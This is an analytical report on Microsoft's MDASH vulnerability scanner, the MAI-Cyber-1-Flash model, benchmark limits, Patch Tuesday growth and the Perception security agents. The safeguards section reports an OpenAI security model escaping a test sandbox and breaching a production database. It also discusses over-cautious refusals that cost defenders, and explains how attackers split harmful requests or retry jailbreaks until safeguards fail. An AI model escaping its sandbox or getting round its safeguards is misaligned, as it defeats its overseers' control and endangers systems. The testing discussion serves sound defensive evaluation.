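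TrendAI takes the case for the harness further, claiming that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. CyberGym's history doesn't support this. In 2025, the best result in Wang and colleagues' tests was GPT-5's 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had scored 83.1%. Agent software also improved in that time, but better models very likely contributed more than a few points.

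There is good evidence that the harness also contributes to the score. Fudan University's Whitzard solved 1,374 tasks using a single inexpensive model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash. 江 reports that this was a 14.5% improvement on DeepSeek's official result and that model usage for the whole benchmark cost less than 5,000 yuan. Whitzard's developers used information from running each program to rule out mistaken ideas about how to reach the flaw.

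Whitzard scored slightly above MDASH with just one model, which also weakens the argument that a system needs several models to do well. A 2025 test by Wang and colleagues gives some support to the argument for variety, but there the variety came from the software around the model. All four agent systems they tested ran GPT-4.1. The systems had similar scores but often solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

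### Whether the benchmark is still useful

Scores this high make it hard to tell good systems apart. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that level 1 is saturated and that the industry should stop using it as the main measure of ability. The company says the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than any improvement in practical security.

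Part of the reason is noise in the tasks. depthfirst found that some failures came from restrictions in the test software, or from contradictions between the description, the fix and the reference answer. Microsoft ran into a similar problem in May. Some of its agents had prepared inputs for the fuzzing tool libFuzzer when the task needed the format of another, honggfuzz. These reproductions counted as failures, although Microsoft considered them otherwise sound.

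The task descriptions are another source of noise. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove uninformative ones, then checked 300 by hand and measured a precision of 96%. If that rate holds across the benchmark, about 60 of the 1,507 tasks have a poor description. MDASH failed almost the same number of tasks in July, though not necessarily the same ones.

TrendAI scored 97%, so noise doesn't cap scores at 90% or 95%. But over repeated rounds of development, its system may have become tuned to some of the benchmark's peculiarities, which is what worries depthfirst.

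A model's training data may also include the answers. Every vulnerability in CyberGym was public by 21 April 2025, and the training data for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash runs to December 2025. To check for this problem, Wang and colleagues compared four older models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. The same check can't be done for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, because every task predates the end of its training data.

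Microsoft excluded overlapping tasks from the successor model's score in November but reported no such exclusions for CyberGym in July. The July score of 95.95% is also consistent with 1,446 successes out of the full 1,507 tasks, which would mean that none were excluded. The score therefore has no protection against memorised answers. This doesn't show that the model had memorised any, and writing a working input takes more than recalling that a flaw exists.

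One remedy is to test models on vulnerabilities newer than those in CyberGym, as the evaluation company Vals AI does. In one track of its test, the model must inspect the code and produce a file that crashes the program. In another, it must repair a flaw, and the grader checks the repair on hidden inputs as well as the original proof of concept.

The Berkeley group has released a harder benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers finding a flaw, proving it and writing a patch. depthfirst considers it much more representative of what security teams do, although it covers a limited range of programming languages and flaws. Microsoft used this benchmark for its successor model in November. That month, OpenAI's headline result for GPT-6 Cyber was 48.5% on ExploitGym, the test of writing working attacks, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*.

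机器之心 reported in November 2026, in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, that both closed and open models routinely exceed 80% on CyberGym and similar older benchmarks. It warned that these scores give the false impression that AI has already broken through human defences.

Microsoft itself warned of the score's limits in June, before making 96% the centrepiece of a product launch. It wrote that the score showed MDASH could reason about a broad set of known vulnerabilities, whereas finding flaws in real software involves "ambiguity, incomplete information, and constantly evolving software ecosystems". It said it would next focus on using MDASH to find previously unknown vulnerabilities at a reasonable cost and on getting them fixed.

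## What MDASH has found in Microsoft's own software

Microsoft has published results from tests of whether MDASH could find known flaws in the company's code, along with a list of 26 new flaws that its engineers found using the system. All of these results are from May and June, before Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

### Tests with known answers

Microsoft's simplest test used StorageDrive, a sample device driver from its job interviews for security researchers. Microsoft had planted 21 vulnerabilities in it, including locking errors, mishandled integers and places where the driver used memory after releasing it. MDASH found all 21 in its default configuration, with no false positives.

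Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. But an interview exercise has to be small enough for a candidate to study, with flaws the candidate can find. A small driver also gives MDASH far fewer chances to report a false positive than Windows does. Some false positives evidently remain after the agents' debate, since Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes a separate proving system for Windows that helps remove them.

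Microsoft also measured recall, the share of known flaws that a system finds. It ran MDASH on old versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components, clfs.sys and tcpip.sys, that still contained these flaws. Clfs.sys is the logging driver for which Microsoft wrote a plugin, and tcpip.sys handles internet traffic. Over five years, the Microsoft Security Response Center had confirmed 28 cases in clfs.sys and 7 in tcpip.sys. MDASH found 27 of the 28 cases in clfs.sys (96%) and all 7 in tcpip.sys.

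Samples this small leave a lot of room for luck. If a system has a probability p of finding each flaw, and the flaws are independent, its chance of finding all n of them is pⁿ. A system that finds only 65% of flaws would still find all seven about one time in 20, because 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. The table applies the same threshold to all three tests:

| Test | Flaws found | Share found | True rate at which a system would do this well one time in 20 |
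|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 100% | 87% |
| clfs.sys | 27 of 28 | 96% | 84% |
| tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% |

The perfect score on tcpip.sys is therefore weaker evidence than the slightly lower score on clfs.sys.

Microsoft designed MDASH's auditors by studying past CVEs and their patches, and it hasn't said whether it left out the 35 cases in the recall tests. If it didn't, some auditors may have been built to find the flaws being tested. The tests include only flaws that someone had already found, so they don't measure how well MDASH finds flaws that human researchers tend to miss, which are the ones Microsoft most needs help with. Microsoft also didn't report how many false positives MDASH produced on the two components.

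Microsoft acknowledges most of this. It says the recall results show that MDASH would have been useful in the past, but don't by themselves predict how many flaws it will find in the future. For evidence of future performance, Microsoft points to the new vulnerabilities MDASH has found.

### The 26 new flaws

Microsoft listed 16 CVEs in May and another ten in June. Most were in the parts of Windows that handle network traffic:

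| Component | What it does | May | June |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| tcpip.sys | Handles internet traffic | 10 | 0 |
| Hyper-V | Runs virtual machines | 0 | 3 |
| IKEEXT | Sets up encrypted connections | 2 | 0 |
| DNS Client | Looks up internet addresses by name | 1 | 1 |
| HTTP.sys | Handles web requests | 1 | 1 |
| DHCP Client | Obtains a network address for the computer | 0 | 2 |
| Netlogon | Checks sign-ins across a company's network | 1 | 0 |
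| Active Directory Domain Services | Manages a company's accounts | 0 | 1 |
| Remote Desktop Client | Connects to another computer's screen | 0 | 1 |
| Windows kernel | Forms the core of the operating system | 0 | 1 |
| Telnet client | Connects to other machines using an old protocol | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **16** | **10** |

Microsoft rated four of the May flaws critical, and all four could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. They include the double free in IKEEXT and a flaw in Netlogon that scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. According to The Record's *Microsoft on pace to break annual vulnerability record* (2026), an attacker might exploit the Netlogon flaw without signing in, by sending a request to the server that controls a company's sign-ins. Two of the June flaws, in the kernel and HTTP.sys, also scored 9.8. The less dangerous flaws include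 six from May that could only disrupt a service and one from June that scored 5.5.

Microsoft presented all 16 of the first group as part of May's Patch Tuesday, but wrote in the same post that it had fixed two of the critical ones in April, so May's release contained at most 14. CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* quotes Microsoft as saying in April that the month's release did "not reflect a significant increase in AI‑driven discoveries". That is compatible with the later announcement, since the April release fixed more than 160 flaws and only two were from this group.

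It isn't clear how much of the work people did. The Record reported that no human researcher had identified the 16 flaws first, and The Next Web's *Microsoft’s record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* credits MDASH with finding them by itself. Microsoft says only that MDASH "helped researchers find" the flaws, and describes close collaboration with two of its teams that specialise in attacking Windows. Those researchers may have chosen the targets, supplied specialist knowledge or judged the results.

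Outside Microsoft's products, the best-documented finds are in the Linux kernel, where the FORGE Labs reports led to 33 CVEs, compared with the 26 Microsoft has itemised in its own software. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published totals for customers, who have good reason not to disclose flaws in their private code.

### How Patch Tuesday grew

Microsoft's monthly security releases have become much larger since it announced MDASH. October's release fixed more flaws than all of 2025's combined (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*). Most of the recent fixes are for Windows, which accounted for 723 of September's (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities*) and 726 of November's (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's November 2026 security update fixes 726 vulnerabilities on Windows*).

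August's total was lower than July's, although Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026) notes that it was still double June's. December's release is due on the 8th.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| March | 79 | The Next Web |
| April | 173 | The Record |
| May | 137 | The Record |
| June | Nearly 200 | Krebs on Security |
| July | 570 | Krebs on Security |
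| August | 398 | Krebs on Security |
| September | 974 | Kapko |
| October | 1,411 | Muncaster |
| November | 1,094 | Huculak |

Other sources give different totals. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts 130 for May and 164 for April. For October, *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) counts four more than Muncaster. The gap is widest for July, for which Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 621.

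Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Microsoft repairs many of its cloud services itself, sometimes before Patch Tuesday, and some analysts leave those fixes out. The news site BleepingComputer excluded them when it counted 400 vulnerabilities for August, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft закрила 400 вразливостей за серпень* (2026).

Counting browser flaws would change the totals even more. Most totals exclude flaws in Chromium, the Google code that Microsoft's Edge browser uses. In June, Adam Barnett of the security company Rapid7 said Microsoft had already patched 360 browser vulnerabilities that month, Krebs on Security reported. Including them would have nearly tripled June's total.

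Some figures may be mistakes. In *Microsoft's Patching* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an article that gives a count of about 620 for August. That is far above the other August counts but almost identical to the higher July counts, so the article probably attached the number to the wrong month.

### How much of the growth comes from MDASH

Microsoft has said AI is helping it find more flaws, but not how many of them MDASH found. *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, which Microsoft published with the May release, says the company itself found "a greater share" of the flaws than in previous months. It says many of these came from AI work, including MDASH, but gives no percentage. It also credits outside researchers who use AI, and says the growth in reports isn't due to any one model or change.

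The timing suggests that MDASH contributed heavily. On 9 July, Microsoft said it had set up dedicated cloud infrastructure to run MDASH at the scale of Windows, and warned customers to expect more fixes in each release. Five days later, it shipped nearly three times as many fixes as in June.

The flaws on the published lists account for very little of the increase. By the counts in the table, Microsoft fixed about 4,800 flaws from May to November, and the 26 credited to MDASH on those lists are about 0.5% of the total. The true share is probably much higher, because Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a similar list since June, just before the largest releases.

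Some of the growth would probably have happened without MDASH. Microsoft credited one of April's flaws to an Anthropic researcher using Claude, and one of June's to OpenAI's Codex. Other companies' releases also fixed more flaws. Google fixed 127 in Chrome on the day of Microsoft's May release, up from 30 the month before, and 429 in one June update.

There is even less evidence about the effect of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. None of the 26 listed flaws dates from after the model's release, and July's record came two weeks before it. The three largest releases came later, but Microsoft hasn't said which of MDASH's models found the flaws they fixed. Some of those flaws may also have been found before the new model was released.

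The new model's contribution to Windows security will remain unknown until Microsoft publishes, for each release, how many flaws MDASH found first and which models it used.

### More fixes and more work

Microsoft says the larger releases are evidence that defenders are getting better at finding flaws. Schneier agrees, calling them a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. A fix protects everyone who installs it, and Microsoft can distribute one to a vast number of computers.

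However, most of the extra fixes are for less severe flaws. CrowdStrike counted 30 critical flaws among May's 130 (23%), and Muncaster reported 70 among October's 1,411 (5%). The total grew about elevenfold, while the number of critical flaws little more than doubled. September's critical share was higher than October's, at more than one flaw in ten.

Windows combines its fixes into cumulative updates, so a release with 1,000 fixes doesn't require 1,000 separate installations. But a company's IT staff still have to test the updates, schedule restarts and decide which machines to update first. Updates can also cause problems. In July, Microsoft paused the rollout for some Dell computers after reports of overheating and sudden shutdowns, according to The Next Web.

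Many organisations were already struggling to keep up with patching. TechInformed cites Verizon data showing that the median time to fully resolve vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose from 32 to 43 days, and that the median organisation had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to fix. TechInformed notes that these figures don't show that AI caused the delay. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. In a survey by Socura, 22% of security chiefs in Britain said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday.

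Severity scores aren't a reliable way to decide which updates to install first. The two flaws that attackers were already exploiting in July scored 7.8 and 5.3, well below dozens of others in the same release. The one they were exploiting in November scored 6.5. It affected Outlook and could reveal a form of the user's password that an attacker could use to sign in.

Microsoft advises customers to consider how exposed each system is and whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, not just how many fixes there are. It also offers tools that install updates automatically and, on some systems, without a restart. These should help large organisations that already manage their devices centrally, but will do less for a company with old machines that it can't easily update.

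### What attackers can learn from a patch

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the program before and after the update and working out why the code changed. If an update made the library's sign-in program reject names longer than 16 characters, an attacker would know to try a longer name at any library that hadn't installed it.

AI makes this comparison faster, and Microsoft warned in its May note that people can now study patches more quickly. The Next Web reports that attackers can build an exploit within hours of a release. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for vulnerability reports, argues in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* that AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software such as Windows.

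If Childs is right, finding more flaws has a drawback for organisations that patch slowly. If MDASH finds a flaw that no attacker would have discovered for years, customers who install the fix are safer, but those who don't are exposed to attackers who have learned about the flaw from the patch. Leaving it unfixed would also be risky, because attackers have AI tools too. The net effect on security depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found anyway and how quickly customers install the fixes.

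### What attackers have exploited so far

The record releases haven't brought a matching rise in attacks on flaws that Microsoft had yet to fix. In the five releases from July to November, analysts reported seven flaws that were attacked before Microsoft fixed them, never more than two in a month. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 4,400 flaws Microsoft fixed.

In September, Childs wrote that there had been no corresponding spike in active exploits "yet", Kapko reported. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Kapko that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles, because few of the new flaws would affect most organisations.

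Attackers still find some flaws before Microsoft fixes them. August's exploited flaw was in a core Windows networking driver. According to InternetUA, the security company Check Point said the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had used it to install a rootkit, a program that hides deep in the operating system. MDASH may have missed the flaw, or Microsoft may not have scanned that driver or finished the repair in time.

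These monthly figures count only flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available, so they don't include attacks that begin with a patch. Childs wrote in November that a fall in exploited zero-days didn't mean there was less exploitation overall.

A broader count comes from the security company VulnCheck. Between January and June 2026, it found the first evidence that attackers had exploited 495 particular CVEs, TechInformed reports. That number is about 1.4% of all the CVEs disclosed in those months. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities VulnCheck identified as found with AI tools, 14, or 1.3%, had such evidence. The similar rates give little reason to think that attackers ignore flaws found with AI, though 14 cases is a small sample and all the data predate Microsoft's largest releases. If the 1.3% rate applied to October's release, attackers would eventually exploit about 18 of its 1,411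 flaws, up from the one they were known to be exploiting when the fixes came out.

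## Safeguards on the model and limits on who may use it

A system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so its skills are called dual-use. In the library's program, the same 17-character name that lets a developer confirm the flaw and test the repair also lets a visitor open everyone's borrowing records.

MDASH depends on proofs of concept, which help both attackers and defenders. Other security tasks favour one side more clearly. Patches mainly help defenders, while malware mainly helps attackers, so a model can refuse to write malware without becoming much worse at defence.

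Microsoft's policy post *From capability to responsibility* recommends testing powerful models before release, giving trusted defenders access in stages, and watching for misuse afterwards. Microsoft limited access to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and trained it to refuse some requests.

### What Microsoft trained the model to refuse

Microsoft says it trained the model to carry out defensive tasks such as patching bugs, and not offensive ones such as deploying malware. Those tasks are easy to tell apart, but the training also included writing proofs of concept, which can range from crashing a program to taking it over. Microsoft must have set a limit somewhere in that range, but it hasn't explained where.

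Microsoft also trained the model to forget content that could help with harmful tasks unrelated to cyber defence, such as developing weapons, other violence, self-harm and endangering children. This is meant to go further than training it to refuse, because a model that only refuses still has the knowledge, and a cleverly worded request may draw it out.

Microsoft's reason for making the model forget some material is that some security models are permissive by design, which makes them easier to misuse. A model that readily answers alarming questions about code might also answer them about other subjects, and forgetting limits what it could reveal. But forgetting can't solve the dual-use problem, because a model that forgot how software flaws work would be useless to MDASH. Microsoft hasn't described its method or reported whether testers could recover the forgotten material.

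The model is cautious with ambiguous requests, so its safeguards may activate when a request lacks context or resembles harmful activity, even if the user has a legitimate defensive goal. Microsoft says it started with strict settings because this was its first model built for security, and that it may adjust them after more testing and use.

### What surrounds the model

Customers can use the model only inside MDASH. They mostly supply code to scan, and MDASH's agents write the requests to the model. This setup probably makes the model harder to manipulate than it would be through a chat window.

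Microsoft also has to approve each customer. Weston told Axios that the company wasn't releasing the model publicly and would rely on its existing vetting of customers on Azure AI Foundry, its platform for AI models. Microsoft hasn't published its vetting criteria.

Approving a customer also doesn't mean approving each scan. FORGE Labs used MDASH on the Linux kernel, whose code anyone can download. An approved customer could presumably scan someone else's open-source program too, then report the flaws or exploit them. Microsoft doesn't explain how it would tell which the customer was doing.

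Suleyman and Gallot write that MDASH also lets customers review records of what the system did and limit which employees have access to it. They say Microsoft encrypts data in MDASH and keeps each customer's data separate.

MDASH runs code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with no internet access. The system deliberately feeds programs inputs that might break them. If an agent's input does more than crash the program, the sandbox should keep the damage from spreading.

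A week before the launch, ITPro reports, OpenAI admitted that one of its security models had escaped a testing environment and breached a production database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A sandbox can help prevent such accidents, but it can't stop a person from misusing a proof of concept, because MDASH is supposed to give its findings to the customer.

As a last layer, Microsoft says it has added guardrails to "monitor and control uses" of the model within MDASH, and it asks users to report abuse to its security response centre. It doesn't say what would trigger an alert or whether a person would review it. The dual-use problem also limits monitoring, since a customer planning to fix a program and one planning to attack it could run identical scans. Monitoring is more likely to catch unusual behaviour, such as an account that suddenly starts scanning software unrelated to its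 owner's business.

### How Microsoft tested the safeguards

Microsoft's AI Red Team helped the developers decide how cautious the model should be. Once training was complete, it began a four-part assessment:

| Part | What the testers did | What Microsoft published about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Measured skills such as generating malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and carrying out long tasks | No scores labelled as part of this assessment |
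| Automated attacks | Used software to generate and adapt attempts to get around the safeguards | No success rate |
| Expert exercises | Explored the model's abilities by hand and placed it in realistic security work | No findings |
| Outside review | Had an independent third party assess the model | No critical-severity findings |

The benchmark tests ran on an isolated network with no access to the internet or to Microsoft's working systems. In the expert exercises, testers checked whether someone could combine several outputs into something more dangerous than any single output. This check is sensible for a dual-use model because an attacker could split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

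For the automated attacks, the team used PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for testing AI systems. The testing system "drew on" more than one million multi-turn conversations in which someone tries to talk a model into breaking its rules. This wording could mean that the system ran more than a million such attacks on MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, or that it used earlier conversations to design new attacks.

Even a million test attacks would show little about the safeguards without a success rate. If one in 1,000 had worked, 1,000 attacks would have got past the safeguards, although many might have been variations on the same trick. The severity of each success also matters because a general description of malware is much less useful to an attacker than a working copy.

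The outside review is the only part with a published result, "no critical-severity findings", and that result is hard to interpret. Microsoft doesn't define "critical" or say how many less severe problems the review found, so the reviewer could have found none or a dozen serious ones just below the threshold. Microsoft also doesn't name the reviewer or say how long the reviewer had, or whether the reviewer tested the model alone or inside MDASH.

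Microsoft reports that the model performed "well and comparably to other Microsoft models" on internal safety tests, but again gives no scores. Microsoft could withhold the exact attacks that worked, since those could help attackers, and still publish overall success rates and the number of findings at each severity level.

Microsoft also hasn't published results for a version without the safety training. Those results would show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

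### What caution costs defenders

Strict safeguards are a particular problem for organisations whose legitimate work looks suspicious. For example, a company that makes tools for authorised test attacks might use MDASH to scan code that closely resembles malware. The model could refuse to scan it, even though a flaw in such a tool could be dangerous.

If the model refuses outright, MDASH can give the task to GPT-5.4, at a higher price. Suppose a scan has 1,000 tasks, with 900 going to the small model and 100 to GPT-5.4. If the small model refuses 2% of its tasks, GPT-5.4 has to do 118, an increase of 18%. Even a low refusal rate can therefore noticeably reduce the savings.

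Microsoft says the model favours "risk-aware completions", which may include answers that leave out details. Such answers could do more harm than refusals. If caution made the model's reports less specific, the debaters might dismiss more real flaws, as they dismissed one on CyberGym after a vague report. MDASH wouldn't record these cases as refusals.

The July CyberGym results suggest that the small model's caution didn't badly disrupt MDASH, at least if Microsoft tested the released model. But each CyberGym task includes a description of the flaw, so the requests may be less ambiguous than in ordinary scans. GPT-5.4 could also have done some of the work that the small model refused.

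To show whether the balance is right, Microsoft would need to publish both how often the model refuses legitimate requests and how often attackers get past its safeguards. Either figure alone could mislead, since a model that refused every request would also stop every attacker.

### Whether limiting access protects more than refusals

To refuse the right requests, a model has to infer a person's intentions from text, which is often impossible when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. Access limits rely instead on information about the customer, and they also prevent attackers from trying repeatedly.

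Suppose each disguised request independently has a 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards. The chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 95% for an attacker who can make 300 attempts, about 10% if monitoring shuts down the account after ten, and zero if the attacker never gets access.

Limiting access is therefore the stronger protection against outsiders. It also keeps them from retraining the model to remove its refusals, which they could do if Microsoft let people download it.

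Access limits do much less against a dishonest employee of an approved customer, or a criminal who has taken over an employee's account. In the EvilTokens campaigns, criminals got into accounts without knowing the password. Once they are inside, only the model's refusals and the customer's own access controls and monitoring remain as protection. Model safeguards and access limits therefore work best together, although good vetting should allow Microsoft to make the model less cautious. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders fewer refusals.

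Limits on MDASH as a whole may matter most, because an attacker would gain much more from the full system than from MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone. The model solved no ExploitGym tasks by itself, but MDASH combines it with GPT-5.4 and the tools to build and run programs.

Even strict limits on MDASH may slow some attackers down but can't keep similar abilities from others. Whitzard's CyberGym result showed that a team can build a comparable system around one inexpensive model.

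Restricted access also excludes some defenders who need help. Microsoft's policy post notes that critical infrastructure often relies on open-source software maintained by volunteers or small teams, and that countries and organisations with few security resources are often the most exposed. These groups seem less likely to be selected as customers than the Fortune 500 companies that Microsoft advertises as MDASH users.

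Other organisations can scan open-source software on the maintainers' behalf, as FORGE Labs did for Linux. The maintainers then don't need access themselves, but they still have to deal with the reports. Microsoft warns that a surge of AI-discovered flaws could overwhelm maintainers.

### Who can use the model now

Microsoft offers MAI-Cyber-1-Flash only to approved MDASH customers. On the model's product page, Microsoft calls these customers "verified defenders" and directs anyone who wants the model to sign up for MDASH. Individual developers can't download the model or call it directly from their own software.

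Microsoft's model card describes a private preview of the model for selected customers, but ITPro reported at the launch that the model would be in public preview from 3 August. ITPro probably confused the model with Project Perception, which was announced on the same day. Microsoft's launch post for Perception gives 3 August as the start of that platform's public preview, so the date does not apply to the model or MDASH.

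Reports also differed on who could join the Perception preview. Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* that it was for business customers already testing MDASH. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reported that it was for all Microsoft customers, which fits better with the term "public preview". Either way, joining the preview didn't necessarily give access to MDASH's code scanner.

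Access to MDASH has widened gradually. Microsoft announced an expanded preview for eligible organisations at its Build conference in early June, and they had to apply through their account representatives. At the end of that month, Microsoft (2026) was still inviting customers to join a private preview. The consulting firm Accenture is among the security partners in the limited preview, according to Microsoft's *MDASH Engaged Partners*. Accenture called the technology "still emerging" but described the early signs as "compelling".

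In September, Microsoft brought MDASH to its cloud for US agencies, again as a preview for selected customers and authorised partners. MeriTalk reports that agencies have had to choose which software to scan first, because they have more code than they can examine in depth. Microsoft told them its newest MAI model was "expected" to halve the cost of a scan, so it is unclear whether the government version was already using the model.

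Perception's general release in November may not have changed MDASH's status. Microsoft was still calling the scanner "Codename MDASH" that month, which suggests it wasn't yet a finished product.

MAI Cyber 2 Flash will replace MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in mid-December. According to TrustList, it too will be available only inside Microsoft's security products. Eligible customers who use MDASH's "MAI profile", apparently a setting that selects Microsoft's own models, will switch to it automatically.

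The switch is automatic, so it matters how Microsoft tested the new model. The four-part assessment covered the model released in July, and its results may not hold for the later version 1.1 or a more capable successor.

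## How Perception's agents work together

MDASH searches source code, but much of a security team's work concerns accounts, emails and machines that people are already using. Perception divides this work among specialised agents that share information and pass tasks to one another.

### What a security team does all day

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts work from alerts, which security software raises when it detects something suspicious, such as a sign-in from an unusual place. Microsoft Defender groups related alerts into incidents, because events that look harmless separately can be steps in a single attack. Microsoft also previewed a feature that gives each incident a priority score from 0 to 100 and shows the main reasons for the score.

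For each incident, an analyst first decides whether the threat is real, a job known as triage. Analysts spend much of their triage time on false alarms. According to Microsoft, at least nine in ten of the emails that employees report as phishing are harmless bulk mail or spam, but an analyst has to check every one to find the few that matter. Microsoft (2026) reports that St. Luke's University Health Network saves its analysts more than 200 hours a month, more than one person's full-time work, by giving this job to an AI agent.

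If the threat is real, the analyst works out how the intruder got in and what they reached, then cuts off their access. The team may also write a detection, which is a rule that raises an alert if the same thing happens again. Finally, someone has to fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

That last job often belongs to a different team, so it can go undone. In *Microsoft’s Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools*, Scott Woodgate, a general manager at Microsoft Security, told Millward (2026) that some firms that run security operations for other companies haven't yet turned what they learn from incidents into fixes. Perception's green agents are meant to solve this problem.

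### From signals to a shared picture

Perception starts with signals, which are records of events such as a sign-in, an email delivery or a program launch. Most come from Microsoft's other security products. Defender monitors devices and email, Entra manages accounts and sign-ins, Intune manages devices, Purview protects data and Sentinel collects logs from many sources.

Microsoft says it receives more than 165 trillion signals a day from its own products and, through more than 500 connectors, from other companies' products, according to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026). That is about 1.9 billion a second, presumably across all customers. Language models could read only a tiny fraction of them, so software has to organise the signals first.

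Different products describe the same event differently. One might record a "user" and another an "account name", so Microsoft is previewing a feature that converts records to a standard format as they arrive. It is also previewing 90 days of built-in storage for Defender data, which would help when an intrusion began weeks before anyone noticed it.

The next layer, context, connects the signals into a continuously updated picture of the organisation. Microsoft's diagram from the July launch shows several maps that make up this picture. An identity graph typically connects people with their accounts and permissions, while an attack graph shows the routes an intruder could take from one machine or account to another. The picture also helps agents judge what is normal for the organisation. For example, a sign-in at 3 a.m. might be suspicious for a librarian but routine for a night guard.

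Microsoft describes this picture as "token-efficient", because agents don't each have to reconstruct it from raw signals. Suppose five agents work on an incident, and each needs background information that takes up 200,000 tokens in raw logs but only 4,000 in a summary:

| Method | Tokens the models read |
|---|---:|
| Each agent reads the raw logs | 5 × 200,000 = 1,000,000 |
| One model summarises the logs, and each agent reads the summary | 200,000 + 5 × 4,000 = 220,000 |
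| Ordinary software prepares the summary, and each agent reads it | 5 × 4,000 = 20,000 |

In this example, sharing the summary saves 78% of the tokens if a model has to write it, and 98% if ordinary software can. It also saves time, because models take longer to process longer inputs and the agents don't repeat one another's searches. The savings would be smaller if agents often had to check details in the raw logs. Keeping the summary up to date also takes computation, even when no agent is using it.

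A shared picture can also spread mistakes. If it lists a public web server as an internal test machine, the red, blue and green agents may all treat the server as unimportant. Futurum's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* raises questions about the platform, including whether its underlying data matches reality.

### Choosing a model for each task

Like MDASH, Perception can use several models. Microsoft says it chooses among them by quality, reliability, response time and cost.

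These criteria can conflict. During an attack, for instance, a quick answer that is probably right may be more useful than a better one that arrives ten minutes later. Microsoft hasn't explained how Perception weighs the criteria or which model each agent normally uses.

### What each agent does

Foley notes that Microsoft didn't invent the team colours, which come from common security terminology. The table shows the agents that Spcnet.it listed after the November release:

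| Agent | Team | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | Red | Maps the systems an attacker could reach and their weaknesses | Generally available |
| Web App Pen Test | Red | Tests web applications by attacking them, with the customer's permission | Preview |
| Triage | Blue | Judges whether alerts are real threats | Generally available |
| Attack Investigation | Blue | Reconstructs attacks and recommends responses | Generally available |
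| Threat Intelligence | Blue | Extracts useful details from articles about attackers | Generally available |
| Detection Authoring | Blue | Drafts rules for detecting attacks | Generally available |
| Posture Prioritization | Green | Ranks weaknesses by importance | Generally available |
| Risk Reduction | Green | Proposes fixes and coordinates them | Public preview |

The status of the Posture Prioritization Agent is less certain than the others, because Kovacs didn't include it among the generally available agents.

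**Red agents** look at the organisation as an attacker would. The Recon Agent finds what is exposed, and the Web App Pen Test Agent checks whether it can break in, looking for problems such as a sign-in page that someone can bypass or a fault in the application's rules. On a library's website, such a fault might let a visitor renew a book that someone else has reserved. The pen test agent reports the affected part of the site, the severity of the problem and a proof of concept.

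**Blue agents** do most of the work that analysts do now. The Triage Agent gives a verdict on each alert and explains its reasoning. Microsoft says the agent can triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, though this figure doesn't measure how often its verdicts are right. According to *Microsoft Perception* (Tadros, 2026), the figure comes from an analysis of about eight million alerts, and coverage varies between organisations.

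The Attack Investigation Agent concentrates on the much smaller number of confirmed threats. It traces an intruder's activity across devices, accounts, email and cloud services, including actions that didn't raise an alert, because an intruder with a stolen account can do a lot that looks like ordinary work. It then produces a timeline, identifies what the intruder compromised and recommends what to do first.

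The Threat Intelligence Agent reads outside articles about attacks and extracts the attackers' behaviour, techniques and traces they leave, such as web addresses. The Detection Authoring Agent drafts rules in KQL, a language for searching logs, and tests them on the organisation's past data. It can then estimate how many alerts a rule would raise, so an analyst can see the estimate before turning the rule on.

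A simplified rule from Spcnet.it shows why the test is useful. The rule looks for an account with more than 20 failed sign-ins from one address within 15 minutes and a successful sign-in. This could catch someone who guesses a password after many attempts. But the rule doesn't require the successful sign-in to come after the failures or from the same address, so it would also flag an employee whose computer kept trying an old password while the employee signed in normally on a phone. If many employees had recently changed their passwords, a test on past data would probably reveal the problem.

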